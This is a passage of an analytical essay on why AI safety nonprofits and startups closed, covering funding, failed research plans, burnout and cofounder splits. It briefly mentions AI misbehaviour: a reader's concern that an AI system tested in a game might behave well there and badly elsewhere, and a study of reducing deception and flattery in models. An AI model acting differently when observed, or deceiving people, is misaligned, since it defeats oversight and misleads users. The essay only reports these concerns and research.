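Other advocacy groups were raising money while the Center was failing to. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington on many AI issues, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several such groups, including the Center. Williams had begun his post believing that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but he gave up that view and objected instead to the standard they set. As he understood it, they wanted outstanding leaders and a staff with long experience of either AI safety or Congress.

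Funders have reason to be stricter with advocates than with researchers, because a clumsy lobbyist can damage other people's work, while a weak research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. Lawmakers and their staff have little time, so a meeting with a poor advocate may take the place of one with a better advocate. A staffer who first hears about AI risk from someone unconvincing may also dismiss the next person to raise it.

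Williams doubted that groups with the same goal compete much for attention. He thought Representative Foster had probably left the Center's demonstration day more interested in AI safety, and reported that Foster had since attended other events on the subject. It isn't possible to tell from this one example whether the Center's event led Foster to attend the later ones, but Williams's view is reasonable for an issue that most offices barely know. It becomes less convincing as more groups ask the same few staffers for meetings.

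Williams worried more about polarization. If lawmakers came to associate AI safety with one party, the other might oppose it on principle, as he thought had happened with climate change. The Center had sought support from both Republicans and Democrats. He also argued that AI was becoming a political issue whatever safety advocates did, so careful advocates could either take part or leave the argument to others. That is a good reason to have advocates in Washington, but it doesn't show that a funder should pay for a team whose political skill it doubts, because advocates who lack that skill are the ones who do the damage.

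Another danger is that a bad law could stay in force, because Congress's decisions last. Green-Lowe valued Congress for the same reason. Williams suggested that a bill could include an expiry date or require Congress to renew it, and asked critics to say which parts of the Center's draft they found dangerous. Few seem to have done so in public.

All this justifies a higher bar for advocacy, as Williams accepted. It is harder to judge whether the bar was too high, because the funders never told the Center exactly where it was. Green-Lowe complained that he still didn't know how many meetings, press mentions or edited bills they would have considered good value for about $2 million. He wanted them to publish scoring criteria, as many ordinary foundations do. He had spent five years running such a system for grants to homelessness services. One grantmaker answered that advocates would try to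 raise their scores by, for example, arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staffers. Green-Lowe thought a funder could prevent this by also scoring the quality of meetings.

Funders want groups to hire experienced advocates, but new advocates need a job to gain experience. Williams found more than ten fellowships that train people for AI safety research and none that lead directly into advocacy. If funders support only veterans, the number of people who can meet their high standard will grow slowly.

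### How far the system favours research

Williams claimed that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, a figure he acknowledged was rough. He judged from public grant lists that under 2% went to direct advocacy, meaning mainly lobbying, then raised the figure because those lists omit individual donors and some funders avoid publishing political grants. He was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the field's finances put it between 1% and 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%.

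He estimated total spending on AI safety at about $800 million a year, which would put advocacy at $20 million, but he thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. The lowest share of the lowest total is $4 million a year, and the highest share of the highest total is $300 million. Advocacy is probably a small part of the field's spending, but outsiders can't determine its share.

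In any case, a small share doesn't prove bias, because lobbying needs no computers and relatively few people, and tax rules keep some donors away from it. Green-Lowe and Williams offered more direct evidence. By Green-Lowe's count, the main funders employed about four people with a research background for every expert in advocacy. Former researchers may well find research easier to judge and more comfortable to fund. Green-Lowe based his count on online profiles, and it can't show how a different panel would have judged any particular application.

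Williams also suspected that funders prefer work with quick, visible results, which puts advocates at a disadvantage. This doesn't fit the Center's case very well, because its staff could report hundreds of meetings, 122 blog posts and 46 press appearances, and funders were still not persuaded. It is also hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's complaint, since he wanted funders to rely more on numbers.

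Some readers suspected a conflict of interest, because several large donors have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do. But Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an early investor in Anthropic, helped pay for the Center's campaign to regulate such companies, which counts against a simple version of this theory. Williams thought it more likely that some influential funders trust the companies to act responsibly and so consider lobbying premature.

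### What the tax status cost

The Center's 501(c)(4) status made donations more expensive because donors could not deduct them from their taxable income. For a donor in the 35% tax bracket who can deduct charitable gifts in full, a $10,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) charity costs $6,500 after tax, while the same gift to the Center would have cost $10,000.

Other donors may be unable to give at all. A charity that passes too much money to lobbying groups can lose its own tax status. Williams estimated that the sources most likely to exclude 501(c)(4)s supply about 38% of American giving: 19% from foundations, 18% from donor-advised funds and half a percent from employers' matching schemes. He hadn't confirmed how strictly these sources were limited. The estimate also covers gifts to every cause, while AI safety depends on a few very large donors, so the Center may have lost more or less than 38%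 of its potential support.

He found that, among the field's own grantmakers, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, excluded 501(c)(4)s and the LTFF appeared never to have funded one. Open Philanthropy told the Center that it held such groups to an "especially high bar" because unfavourable tax treatment and political sensitivity made money for them scarce.

The usual remedy is to set up two linked organizations, a 501(c)(3) for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying. The Center was doing this when its money ran out. A donor had pledged to support the new charity, but IRS delays held up the gift. Open Philanthropy's staff said that much of what the Center did well, such as developing policy and educating lawmakers, didn't require a lobbying group. Had the founders created the charity in 2023, they could probably have paid for some reports and briefings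 with deductible gifts and kept the scarcer money for lobbying.

Open Philanthropy's email suggests that the Center closed for a combination of reasons. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted the Center's political skill, and they held it to a stricter standard because it was a lobbying group with few possible donors. A stronger team might have met that standard, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did, and the Center's own team might have faced a lower one if it had been doing research. Because few other donors could easily step in, the doubts of a handful of funders were enough to close the Center.

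### After June 2025

The Center stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff, but Green-Lowe kept the corporation and its website. A small reserve still paid for confidential reviews of important federal bills and for a network of grassroots volunteers, so the Center is closer to dormant than dissolved. In August 2026 it was still inviting donors to fund a restart, which would cost about $150,000 a month and require at least six months' funding, or about $900,000, in hand.

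Williams hoped someone else would found a "CAIP 2.0", and he compiled internal documents to help them. Several people he spoke to liked the idea. One adviser thought it would need a leader with management experience, a good grasp of catastrophic risks and a record of changing policy in Washington, and suggested that two people might have to share the role.

It is unclear whether anyone had taken up that role by late 2026. In August of that year, the Center's donation page named no successor. When the Center closed, other groups were already doing some of the same work. The AI Policy Network lobbied Congress on AI and national security, the Secure AI Project worked on state laws, and PauseAI US campaigned for a treaty banning superintelligence until it could be made safe. In 2025, Williams knew of no advocacy group still developing a comprehensive federal bill like the one the Center had drafted.

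## Research plans that failed a test or lost their premise

Some founders stop because they no longer believe in their own plans, unlike the staff of the Center for AI Policy, who still believed in theirs when it closed because of funders' doubts. A plan for research or training usually depends on several claims being true at once, such as claims about how AI models behave, what customers will buy or what people can learn in a few months. If a plan needs four independent claims to be true and each has a 67% chance, there is about a 20% chance that all four are true, even though the founder could defend each one separately.

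An experiment can refute a claim by producing a result that would be impossible or very unlikely if the claim were true. Events can also overtake a plan, as when commercial products caught up with Coordinal's tools. If money, time or patience runs out before anyone has done a proper test, the claim is unvalidated, meaning that nobody has shown whether it is true. A later founder should avoid a refuted plan but might sensibly try an unvalidated one again.

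### AISafety.com

The startup AISafety.com depended on one claim about AI models and several about business. Its founders had noticed that GPT-3 kept failing at office tasks that required wider judgement. For example, when a customer asks whether a product can arrive by a certain date and the delivery would just miss it, a human clerk might bend the usual procedure because the order could be very profitable. The team couldn't get GPT-3 to do the same. Elverlin suspected that large language models were generally unable to reason strategically. If so, estimates of when they would become dangerous needed to change, which is why he wanted companies' data.

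In November 2021 Elverlin estimated that the company had a 20% chance of success, and his colleagues agreed. The company was more optimistic in its application to the LTFF, where it put the chance of failure at 60%. Both estimates meant that the company would probably fail, and he and the fund put roughly $105,000 into it.

Elverlin had trouble finding customers, partly because he kept the startup as quiet as he could to avoid drawing attention to new uses of AI. In spring 2022 a personal contact helped him sell a preliminary project to a large company for $1,300 a month. He built an Outlook plug-in that checked Word documents. The client was very satisfied, but the work took longer than he expected and yielded none of the data he wanted. A full year of those fees would have come to $15,600, about 15% of the $105,000.

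Both sides saw this as a trial for a larger project, in which several GPT-3 models would act on incoming emails. The first task was to sort a shared mailbox and assign the work to people. Early experiments suggested that GPT-3 could do this, but the team struggled with Microsoft's cloud platform and with the software that lets one program log in to another. Freelancers helped only somewhat. Two of the four original members had left by then, one because the first sale had made his role redundant and the other for a PhD.

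The client's automation department insisted on being the intermediary between the startup's software and the employees who would use it. Elverlin objected without success, and soon discovered that the department had started a rival project. The employees liked his demonstration, but his main supporter in purchasing said he had no time to decide, then stalled for a month. Elverlin concluded, correctly, that the company would choose its own version.

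Two other problems arose at about the same time. Microsoft appeared to be planning to build language models into Office, which would make it hard for a tiny competitor to profit. And when the team tried GPT-4, the results suggested that GPT-3's failures came from its limited general abilities and probably revealed nothing special about strategic reasoning. Elverlin stopped the business in April 2023 because of all three problems and published his account in May.

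Of the three, only the GPT-4 result would have ended the plan by itself. After losing its one big client, the company could have looked for another, although it had little money and its founder considered sales his weak point. Microsoft's entry threatened the company's profits, but Elverlin's product could be customized more closely, and a grant-funded company might have accepted a loss in exchange for good data. Once the data had lost its research value, however, the founder had no safety reason to find another client or compete with Microsoft. He would have been running an office software company despite his strong moral objection to advancing AI.

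Elverlin had proposed that language models in general couldn't reason strategically, so when a newer model no longer showed the same failures, that was strong evidence against his theory. He later called it "falsified". The experiments didn't rule out strategic weaknesses in language models, or show that data from real businesses is useless for safety research. Elverlin had also considered using the data to evaluate models, but nobody tested that version of the plan. He thought the data would be much messier than the tests other evaluators built, which has advantages as well as drawbacks.

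The company could have found some of its problems much earlier. One reader suggested a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which people do the work by hand while the customer sees only the finished service. Elverlin replied that speed was a large part of what he was selling, but that the client would probably have accepted a slower service for the first couple of months, and that the company might then have "failed faster". A manual trial could have led the client to decide about the full project before the team spent months on login software, though it wouldn't have shown whether GPT-3 could do the work.

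He couldn't have run the decisive experiment before GPT-4 existed. But he could have given the same invented emails to smaller and larger versions of GPT-3, without needing a client, plug-in or contract. If the larger versions had made sensible exceptions to the rules more often, that would have been weak evidence that the problem would shrink as models improved.

The order of the tests affects how much time a failed project takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding out whether a client will buy takes 12 months, testing the research idea takes two, and each test has a 50% chance of ending the project. A founder who starts with the client will spend 13 months on average, because the two-month test is needed only half the time. A founder who starts with the research idea will spend eight months on average. AISafety.com spent most of its effort on the slow test, partly because the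 founders wanted data that only a real client could supply.

### Refine

Refine, a programme for training researchers, stopped after its first five participants. Adam Shimi ran it in 2022 at Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wanted to find people who would do conceptual research on why alignment is hard and what a solution would have to achieve.

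Shimi thought existing programmes mostly taught newcomers to work on established ideas under an experienced researcher. Those who tried to start alone struggled because most feedback in the field comes from asking other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any, as Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* explained. Refine offered three months in London with travel, housing, an office and about $3,000 a month after tax. For five people, the stipends alone came to about $45,000.

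Participants would spend the first month discussing what the alignment problem is and what earlier researchers had assumed about it. In the other two months, they would propose ideas, test them, and keep or discard them. Shimi hoped each participant would finish with an idea that a funder would support for another six months. His larger aim was to produce researchers whose whole approach differed radically from existing approaches.

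Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) gives the program a score of zero out of five on that larger aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established work. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt the need to learn more first. At least two had arguably met the more modest aim of leaving with an idea to pursue.

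The participants also published about 25 posts. *Refine*, LessWrong's index page for the programme, includes one on how to compare alignment proposals across different risk scenarios and another on treating AI safety as an engineering safety problem. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. These answers may well be sincere, but giving participants a good three months is much easier than producing a new line of research.

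Shimi blamed the result on how he had run the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community interested in reasoning and AI), so his applicants had similar backgrounds, and linguists or sociologists were unlikely to apply. Every participant also needed to get better at at least one thing independent research requires, such as coping with the emotional and financial strain or generating their own ideas.

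Shimi thought Refine should have included more exercises and an early survey of existing research. That might have made participants productive sooner, but it might also have made their ideas less unusual. When he opened the programme, he had warned that people who know a field well tend to dismiss ideas that don't fit it. A future version of Refine would have to decide how much of the field to teach before asking participants for new ideas.

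Zero out of five is weak evidence about whether the basic idea could work. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new approach, all five would still fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and if the chance was 10%, they would all fail 59% of the time. A true rate above about 45% is unlikely, because all five would then fail less than one time in 20. But even one original researcher in every ten participants might be worth paying for. Shimi also counted the results only weeks after the programme ended, when a slow thinker might have had little to show.

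Shimi had other reasons to stop. A programme that actually aimed at his target would take more effort, and SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was already expanding conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. He believed he was doing a worse job than most of the field-builders he knew, and he preferred to work on Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how researchers should approach the alignment problem.

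Shimi had also come to doubt the target. A programme that trains new researchers leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, for them to answer later. Shimi thought this could make sense if powerful AI were a long way off, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he now had a plan for tackling the question directly, so training others seemed a poor use of his time. This would have been a reason to stop even if one or two participants had met the target.

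Refine's plan was therefore never validated. Others have since tried something similar. *AFFINE* describes an intensive seminar where participants taught one another about the fundamental difficulties of alignment. The seminar shows that people are still interested in this kind of training, but not whether Refine would have produced original researchers if it had recruited better.

### A five-week programme that started late

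The Moonshot Alignment Program failed before it could test its main idea. AI Plans, a small group that also runs research hackathons, planned it for 2 August to 6 September 2025. The programme's page, *Moonshot Alignment Program*, invited people to join small teams, look for ways to give AI models particular values, and show experimentally that their methods worked. They could choose among four tracks, including mathematical theories of agents and approaches based on neuroscience. Participation was free. To help pay for the programme, *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* offered a 15-minute talk slot for €2,000 and tickets to a poster evening.

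*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organizer's account, reports that 298 people applied, about half of them with PhDs. But the programme started two weeks late and was somewhat disorganized at first, and only about 15 people took part.

That is 5% of the applicants. The other 95% includes both people who dropped out and people the organizer turned down, and the organizer doesn't say how many it turned down. The delay probably put off many of those who had a place, especially if they had taken time off work. Some applicants to a free programme would have changed their minds anyway.

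Much of the delay came from a promise to give personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, which covered all 298 people who applied. Even at 15 minutes each, the replies would take about 75 hours, nearly two working weeks. The organizer had expected to share the work with colleagues who were more technical. But reviewers also needed to write clearly, understand what alignment research required and have several free hours a day, and only the organizer met all of these conditions.

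A colleague tried to speed up the review of applicants with software based on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons between pairs of people into a score for each person. If one applicant scores three and another scores one, the model predicts that a reviewer will prefer the first three times out of four. Repairing and adjusting the software took several days, and reviewing by hand proved faster. The organizer had suspected the software was too complicated but didn't want to discourage a volunteer.

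The research guides for the tracks caused further delay. The organizer had expected a high-level guide to be fairly easy to write, but each one took a lot of reading and mathematics, even for the more technical team members.

The organizer considers most of these mistakes fixable and intends to try again. Next time the team would have at least three months to prepare. Only the first 50 applicants would get personal feedback, which would take about 12 hours at 15 minutes each, and the others would get a short standard reason for their rejection. Participants would start with a reading list, and experienced researchers would help earlier. One commenter suggested that if feedback threatens the start date, the team should drop it or send it a month after the programme ends. That seems right, since the programme existed to do research and the feedback was an extra.

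Better preparation could get the next programme started on time, but it wouldn't show whether five weeks is long enough for a small team to make progress on the hardest part of alignment. The trouble with the guides is a mild reason to doubt that it is, because participants would have to master much of the same material before doing anything new. But many applicants were highly trained, and a good team might need to learn only part of that material. The organizer would need to run a full programme with capable teams to find out.

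### Encultured AI's move from games to health care

Encultured AI changed its product, and its founders have explained only part of the change. In August 2022, *Announcing Encultured AI* presented a plan for an online video game that would also be a testing ground for AI. Researchers could put an experimental system into the game and watch how it affected the human players. The founders reasoned that if the system spoiled the game for the players, nobody should let it act unsupervised in the real world.

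Encultured AI considered health care before it chose video games. *Encultured AI Part 2* compares six kinds of service by whether a company could grow safely, obtain useful data and test how AI helps people with physical needs, all without worrying rival governments. Health care "came close to being our top choice", but privacy rules made its data hard to use. A video game could simulate physical needs without collecting medical records.

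Some readers had doubts from the start. One, who had been part of several failed attempts to make games, gave an 80% chance that the founders would find the work much harder than they expected and give up within a year. Others pointed out that the team included a game developer and that one of its founders, Andrew Critch, had successful projects behind him. Another reader questioned the research itself, because an AI system that realized it was being tested in a game might behave well there and badly elsewhere.

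The company later turned to health care. Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* lists the company as the parent of HealthcareAgents, Critch's health startup. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch described moving from game theory research to video game environments where AI and people could look after one another, and then to health care in the real economy.

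He chose health care because he feared that companies might gradually build an economy that served machines and no longer needed people, and he wanted to strengthen industries that exist to serve humans. A profitable health company would help patients now and have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well. He also thought health care would force developers to face practical alignment questions, such as how AI can help people while respecting their choices.

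In 2022, strict privacy rules had put the founders off health care, which they had wanted as a source of data for testing AI. The rules are a smaller problem for their new company, HealthcareAgents, because it earns its money by helping patients rather than using their records for research. In the comments under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch explained that the company collects a patient's records, researches a health question and prepares the patient for a doctor's appointment, but doesn't train AI on sensitive patient data.

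Critch didn't explain why the game stopped. The team might have found it too expensive, lost faith in it as a test of AI, or come to prefer health care. Two years after the announcement, a reader asked whether another team should take up the idea and requested a post-mortem, but the founders don't appear to have published one. Without their reasons, nobody can fairly count the game as a refuted plan or credit the reader who predicted they would give up.

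### Whether early closure kills slow research

Some research takes years to show a result, so a founder or funder who closes every project without quick results will close good ones too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a research plan has a 30% chance of being sound. A sound plan has a 20% chance of producing a convincing result within two years, and an unsound plan has a 5% chance of producing one that only looks convincing. If two years pass without a result, the chance that the plan is sound falls only to about 27%. If a sound plan instead had a 90% chance of producing a result in that time, two years without one would lower the chance that the plan is sound to about 4%.

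This is a good argument against closing a slow project just because it hasn't yet succeeded. It doesn't justify funding one forever, since the money and people could support other plans, and a plan that no result could count against would never end. Sound research that needs 15 years may also come too late if powerful AI arrives sooner, which is why Shimi thought the case for training a new generation was stronger if there was more time.

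The objection applies best to Refine, which closed after a single small group and a very early count of its results. Even there, it is unclear how much was lost, because Shimi left to do slow, fundamental research himself and other programmes continued to train conceptual researchers. The objection is weak for AISafety.com, because another year of funding might have won the startup a client but wouldn't have saved a theory that a newer model had already undermined.

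A slow project can reduce the risk by starting with an inexpensive step that its later work depends on. In the comments under *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, one reader criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much older research group, for planning to build a safe, self-improving AI with a small team. Another replied that the plan had "failed gracefully" because its first step, solving the theory of how agents work, didn't require much money. If the theory proved too hard, the institute would find out before it tried to build anything.

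Shimi could have run a similar check on Refine by asking outside researchers to read each participant's proposal a year later, with the author's name removed, and judge how far it differed from existing work. This would have cost much less than a second group of participants and given the first group time to develop their ideas.

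## Founder exhaustion and cofounder splits

An organization can also close because the people running it are worn out or can no longer work together. AI Safety Support's founder cited both burnout and lack of money when he closed it. Ronak Mehta, the last founder still working at Coordinal Research, decided in February 2026 to stop unless someone funded the work. Coefficient Giving turned him down about two months later.

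### Burnout and small organizations

The World Health Organization, in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that a person hasn't managed successfully. Its three dimensions are exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The definition covers only work, and the WHO doesn't class burnout as a medical condition. Founders often use the word more loosely, but someone who is tired after a hard month and still keen and effective isn't burned out by this definition.

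Small organizations are prone to burnout because one person may do the management, research and fundraising. In a group of ten, one person can raise money full-time while the other nine carry on with the research. If fundraising takes a third of a sole founder's week, the research takes 50% longer. Funders want to see results, so slower research also prolongs the fundraising. The founder can't easily rest, because the organization would still have bills to pay while no work was getting done.

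For *State of Nonprofits 2026*, Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau (2026) surveyed the heads of 887 US nonprofits in February 2026, and 380 replied. Of these, 46% said their own burnout was "very much" a concern, up from 29% in 2025 and 33% in 2024. The rise since 2025 also appeared among the roughly 300 who had answered in both years, so it didn't come only from a change in who replied.

Leaders can worry about burnout without being burned out, and the survey missed those who had already quit because of it. Many of the nonprofits were also dealing with cuts in government funding and greater demand for services such as food aid, which small AI research groups mostly don't face. Both kinds of organization have trouble with grants, and almost 60% of the leaders surveyed said foundation grants had become harder to win since January 2025.

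Some higher published percentages measure leaders' concern about burnout among their staff. *CEP's Latest Report on Nonprofits Reveals "A Wild World" of Burnout* reports that 95% of leaders were concerned, including those who were only slightly concerned, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Burnout Still Plagues Nonprofits, New Study Finds* (2024) gives 69%. Both figures come from the 2024 edition of the same survey, which had 239 respondents. The 33% above is the share of leaders who were very concerned about their own burnout that year.

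### Coordinal Research, 2024 to 2026

Mehta left a job as a machine-learning engineer in autumn 2024, after a research training programme, and joined Catalyze Impact, an incubator that helps people find cofounders for AI safety organizations. He and his first partner there stopped working together in late January 2025. He then joined Jacques Thibodeau, another researcher from the incubator, to build the automated research platform that became Coordinal.

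They spent much of the next few months applying for grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, and won none. In their pitch on Manifund, they asked for a small sum, mainly for computing. They were confident that examples of automated research would persuade larger funders within three months. They listed four likely causes of failure: AI models might not be good enough, computing might cost too much, researchers might not adopt the tools, and the tools might speed up the development of more powerful AI. They didn't mention exhaustion, a split between founders or competition from the AI companies' own products.

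In April 2025, a funder who had earlier rejected both founders' pitches met Mehta again through a shared office. Mehta spent about three hours on an email to the funder, and it worked. His Manifund page shows donations of $85,000, $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, plus $62 in small gifts. After the founders decided on a business rather than a nonprofit, Mehta told donors that the company had signed a SAFE for the full amount. If the company were sold, Manifund would credit each donor's balance with their share of the proceeds.

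A SAFE turns into shares at a later funding round and, unlike a loan, carries no interest and has no repayment date. Under Coordinal's "most favoured nation" clause, if a later investor had negotiated a 20% discount on the share price, the original $125,000 could have bought shares worth $156,250. Coordinal never reached another round, so the donors received no shares, but Mehta had no debt to repay when he stopped.

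In September 2025 the founders joined an accelerator and began building another product, software for overseeing AI agents. They found that investors mostly wanted security products and that raising much money would mean giving up many of their safety aims. They split in October, but separating cleanly took time because each owned half the company. Mehta began working with a second cofounder, Leo McKee-Reid, in November, and they parted in late January 2026. Mehta cited only "standard reasons" for the splits and said both cofounders had acted in good faith.

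Mehta then made a final push to finish the platform and show that it could do research. He tested its research ability on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks. A score of 0 means the AI system did not improve the code it was given, and 1 means it matched an expert's reference solution. In a month, Mehta spent about $30,000 on computing and raised his average score from 0.547 to 1.624. He used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, so he credited the improvement to his own software around the model.

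The average makes the system look more consistent than it was. Only three of the seven tasks scored well above the reference solution. If the other four scored about 1 or less, those three must have averaged about 2.5 or more. Mehta also left out outliers and improved his software on the same tasks he used to measure it, over about 17 full runs and 77 single-task runs. The result is good evidence that he had fixed many faults in the system, but weaker evidence that it would do well on a new research problem.

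The platform did worse when Mehta showed it to a friend in mid-February. The friend was supposed to log in, paste in a research idea and start the system, but couldn't work out the interface. It had too many settings, and it wasn't clear how large a project to enter. Mehta realized he was much further from a usable product than he had thought. He was burned out and decided not to continue without funding.

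He had been talking to Coefficient Giving since December, and its staff were interested in a budget for replicating research automatically. He asked for $1 million for a year, with about $250,000 for computing and the rest to pay the equivalent of five and a half full-time people roughly $136,000 each. Coefficient Giving declined in April, saying he had too little research experience. By then he had lost interest in continuing and didn't contest the decision.

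### Which cause came first

Mehta blamed exhaustion, constant fundraising, too wide a scope, showing his work too late, and competition from tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before the company existed, he was already raising money and the prototype was growing beyond its original purpose. Claude Code then made an early version of his software obsolete during 2025. Exhaustion first appears in his account in February 2026, though he may have been tired long before he recognized it. It seems to have resulted mostly from the other problems and then to have become the immediate reason he stopped.

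Lack of money explains much of the exhaustion. Mehta was building an organization, doing research engineering and running cloud infrastructure, often alone. He estimated that hiring people for those three jobs would have cost nearly $1 million a year. Waiting six months for a grant decision would have used up $30,000 of his savings, at $5,000 a month.

The company could have paid for the RE-Bench work earlier. It had its $125,000 in 2025, the tests would have cost less than a quarter of that, and the model Mehta used was available from May of that year. But the founders spent cautiously, partly because they might change direction and partly because they didn't know whether Thibodeau, a Canadian, would be allowed to work in the United States. Mehta later thought he should have run the tests six to ten months earlier and ignored the platform.

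The founder's decision to build a whole platform before producing results seems to have been the first of the causes within his control. It left him with little to show funders, which prolonged the fundraising, and without funding he had to keep doing most of the work himself. His high standards made this worse, because he rarely thought anything was ready to show.

Earlier results could have answered Coefficient Giving's doubts about Mehta's research experience, but they might still not have won him a grant. He recalled that at least one other funder passed because he hadn't estimated how much the project would reduce the risk from AI. He had considered such estimates meaningless but later regretted not supplying one. A commenter defended his original view, arguing that invented numbers are too imprecise to guide a decision.

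Competition would have been a problem even for a rested, well-funded team. By the time Mehta had his RE-Bench results, newer models matched or beat them without his software. AI companies now support similar research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes work from an Anthropic fellowship in which AI systems devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery.

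Outsiders may still have useful work to do. Mehta's former cofounder, Leo McKee-Reid, is building a platform at Neolithic for developing tests of dangerous AI capabilities (Foresight Institute, *Leo McKee-Reid*, 2026). This is narrower than a system meant to accept any research task. Coordinal might have lasted longer with a similarly limited product, though a later version of Claude Code could have overtaken that too.

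### Whether a small grant can do harm

Mehta suggested that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, because it keeps a founder trying without providing enough to succeed. At Coordinal, he said, more than half of the $125,000 would go on computing and contractors. That left less than $62,500 for salaries, or at most about $5,200 a month for each of two founders over six months, which is very little in the San Francisco Bay Area. He thought the project needed at least six to twelve months without anyone having to think about fundraising.

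The case for small grants is that they can pay for a test before anyone commits to the full cost. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of producing $4 million in value. A funder who pays for it outright loses $200,000 on average. If a $100,000 test can reliably show whether the project will succeed, the funder can pay the $1 million only after a good result, and gains $500,000 on average (0.2 × $3 million − $100,000).

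That gain disappears if nobody will fund the next stage. If the founder could have done $150,000 worth of other useful work during the test, its real cost rises to $250,000, and it is worth running only if a good result has at least a 42% chance of leading to full funding. A founder who spends the small grant on something other than a test is even worse off, because the money runs out without producing a test result.

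*What Do Venture Capitalists Do?* (Gorman and Sahlman, 1989) explains that venture capitalists generally provide as little cash as they can and tie further payments to milestones, so that they can stop early if a company does badly. This also leaves the company with few reserves when something unexpected happens. But an investor with a seat on the board typically spent about 80 hours a year at the company and 30 on the phone. Investors said they helped about three-quarters of the companies they actively worked with to raise more money, and ranked this as their most important service. Mehta, by contrast, described six-month grant cycles in which he had no contact with the funder.

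Small grants also reduce the losses when an organization fails. Coordinal had no staff to lay off, and its donors risked no more than $125,000. Mehta kept a working research system and the skills he gained by building it. If he had received the $1 million he asked for, he might have spent another year building a product that AI companies were about to overtake, and then had to lay off a whole team.

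His warning is therefore persuasive for a small grant meant to support a large project indefinitely, but not for one that pays for a clear test. The $30,000 of RE-Bench work was a suitable test for a small grant, although he ran it too late. This distinction matters for funders such as the Transformative AI Fund, whose larger grants are about the size of Coordinal's funding. They could agree with a founder in advance on what result would justify more money and when to stop if the project hasn't produced it.

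### How common cofounder splits are

Cofounders often part, even in companies that have raised money. Carta's *Dynamic duos*, which draws on data from the company's software for managing startup shares, reports that 25% to 35% of two-founder teams formed between 2016 and 2021 had separated within five years. *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining* (Walker, 2026) covers 18,920 American startups with two founders and some outside investment. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a founder by their fourth year, or about 7% a year. These counts are probably too low because, as Walker (2025) notes in *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding*, some disputes destroy the company before anyone formally leaves.

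Mehta's three partnerships all ended within about a year, which is unusually fast compared with Carta's figures. But the first ended in the incubator, before there was a company with shares, so Carta's figures wouldn't include a split like that. He thought both later splits were right and should have happened sooner. In his view, founders hear that they need a cofounder partly because funders want protection in case one person leaves.

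Some incubators build their programmes around that advice. Ambitious Impact, which has launched about 50 charities, provides each participant with a cofounder, training and a seed grant. Startup investors also seem to favour pairs. According to Carta, solo founders and two-founder teams each made up 36% of new startups in 2025, but solo founders raised only 20% of funding rounds, while two-founder teams raised 36%. Part of the gap may exist because many companies that raised money in 2025 started when solo founders were less common. Some solo founders may also not want outside investors.

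The often-repeated claim that cofounder conflict causes 65% of startup failures comes from a survey that didn't list conflict between founders as a possible cause. Gorman and Sahlman sent the questionnaire to about 100 venture capitalists in December 1984. The 49 who replied described 96 companies that had fallen so far short of their goals that their survival was in danger. They ranked "ineffective senior management" as the main cause for 62 of these companies, or 65%.

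*Reasons for Failure in High-Potential Startups* (Wasserman, 2012) described the 65% as "people problems" and gave tension between founders as the first example. CNNMoney's *Fighting co-founders doom startups* (2014) reported that 65% of promising startups fail because of conflict among cofounders, and credited the finding to Wasserman's research on 10,000 founders. The figure originally came from investors' opinions about management in 96 troubled companies, so it was not a failure rate for startups in general.

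Even the original number may be biased, because Gorman and Sahlman noted that investors deal mainly with senior managers and may therefore blame any failure on them. The investors also blamed senior management alone in only seven of the 96 cases. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, a later and much larger survey of 885 investors, also found that they attribute success and failure more to the team than to the business, but it still records only what investors believe.

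Founders' deaths are better evidence of how much a founder matters than resignations are, because a death is less likely to be a response to the company's troubles. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), Becker and Hvide studied nearly 1,500 such deaths and found large, lasting damage to growth and profits. In small startups, the damage came mainly through companies failing to survive. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the sample came from 73,000 Norwegian firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and the study counted anyone who had owned at least 10% at the start as an entrepreneur.

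*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) nevertheless found evidence that replacing a founder improved performance in companies backed by venture capital. In a simple comparison, startups that replace a founder do worse, but struggling companies may be more likely to make the change. To account for this, the study used changes to 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining rivals. These changes affected how many outside executives were available, regardless of how a particular startup was doing.

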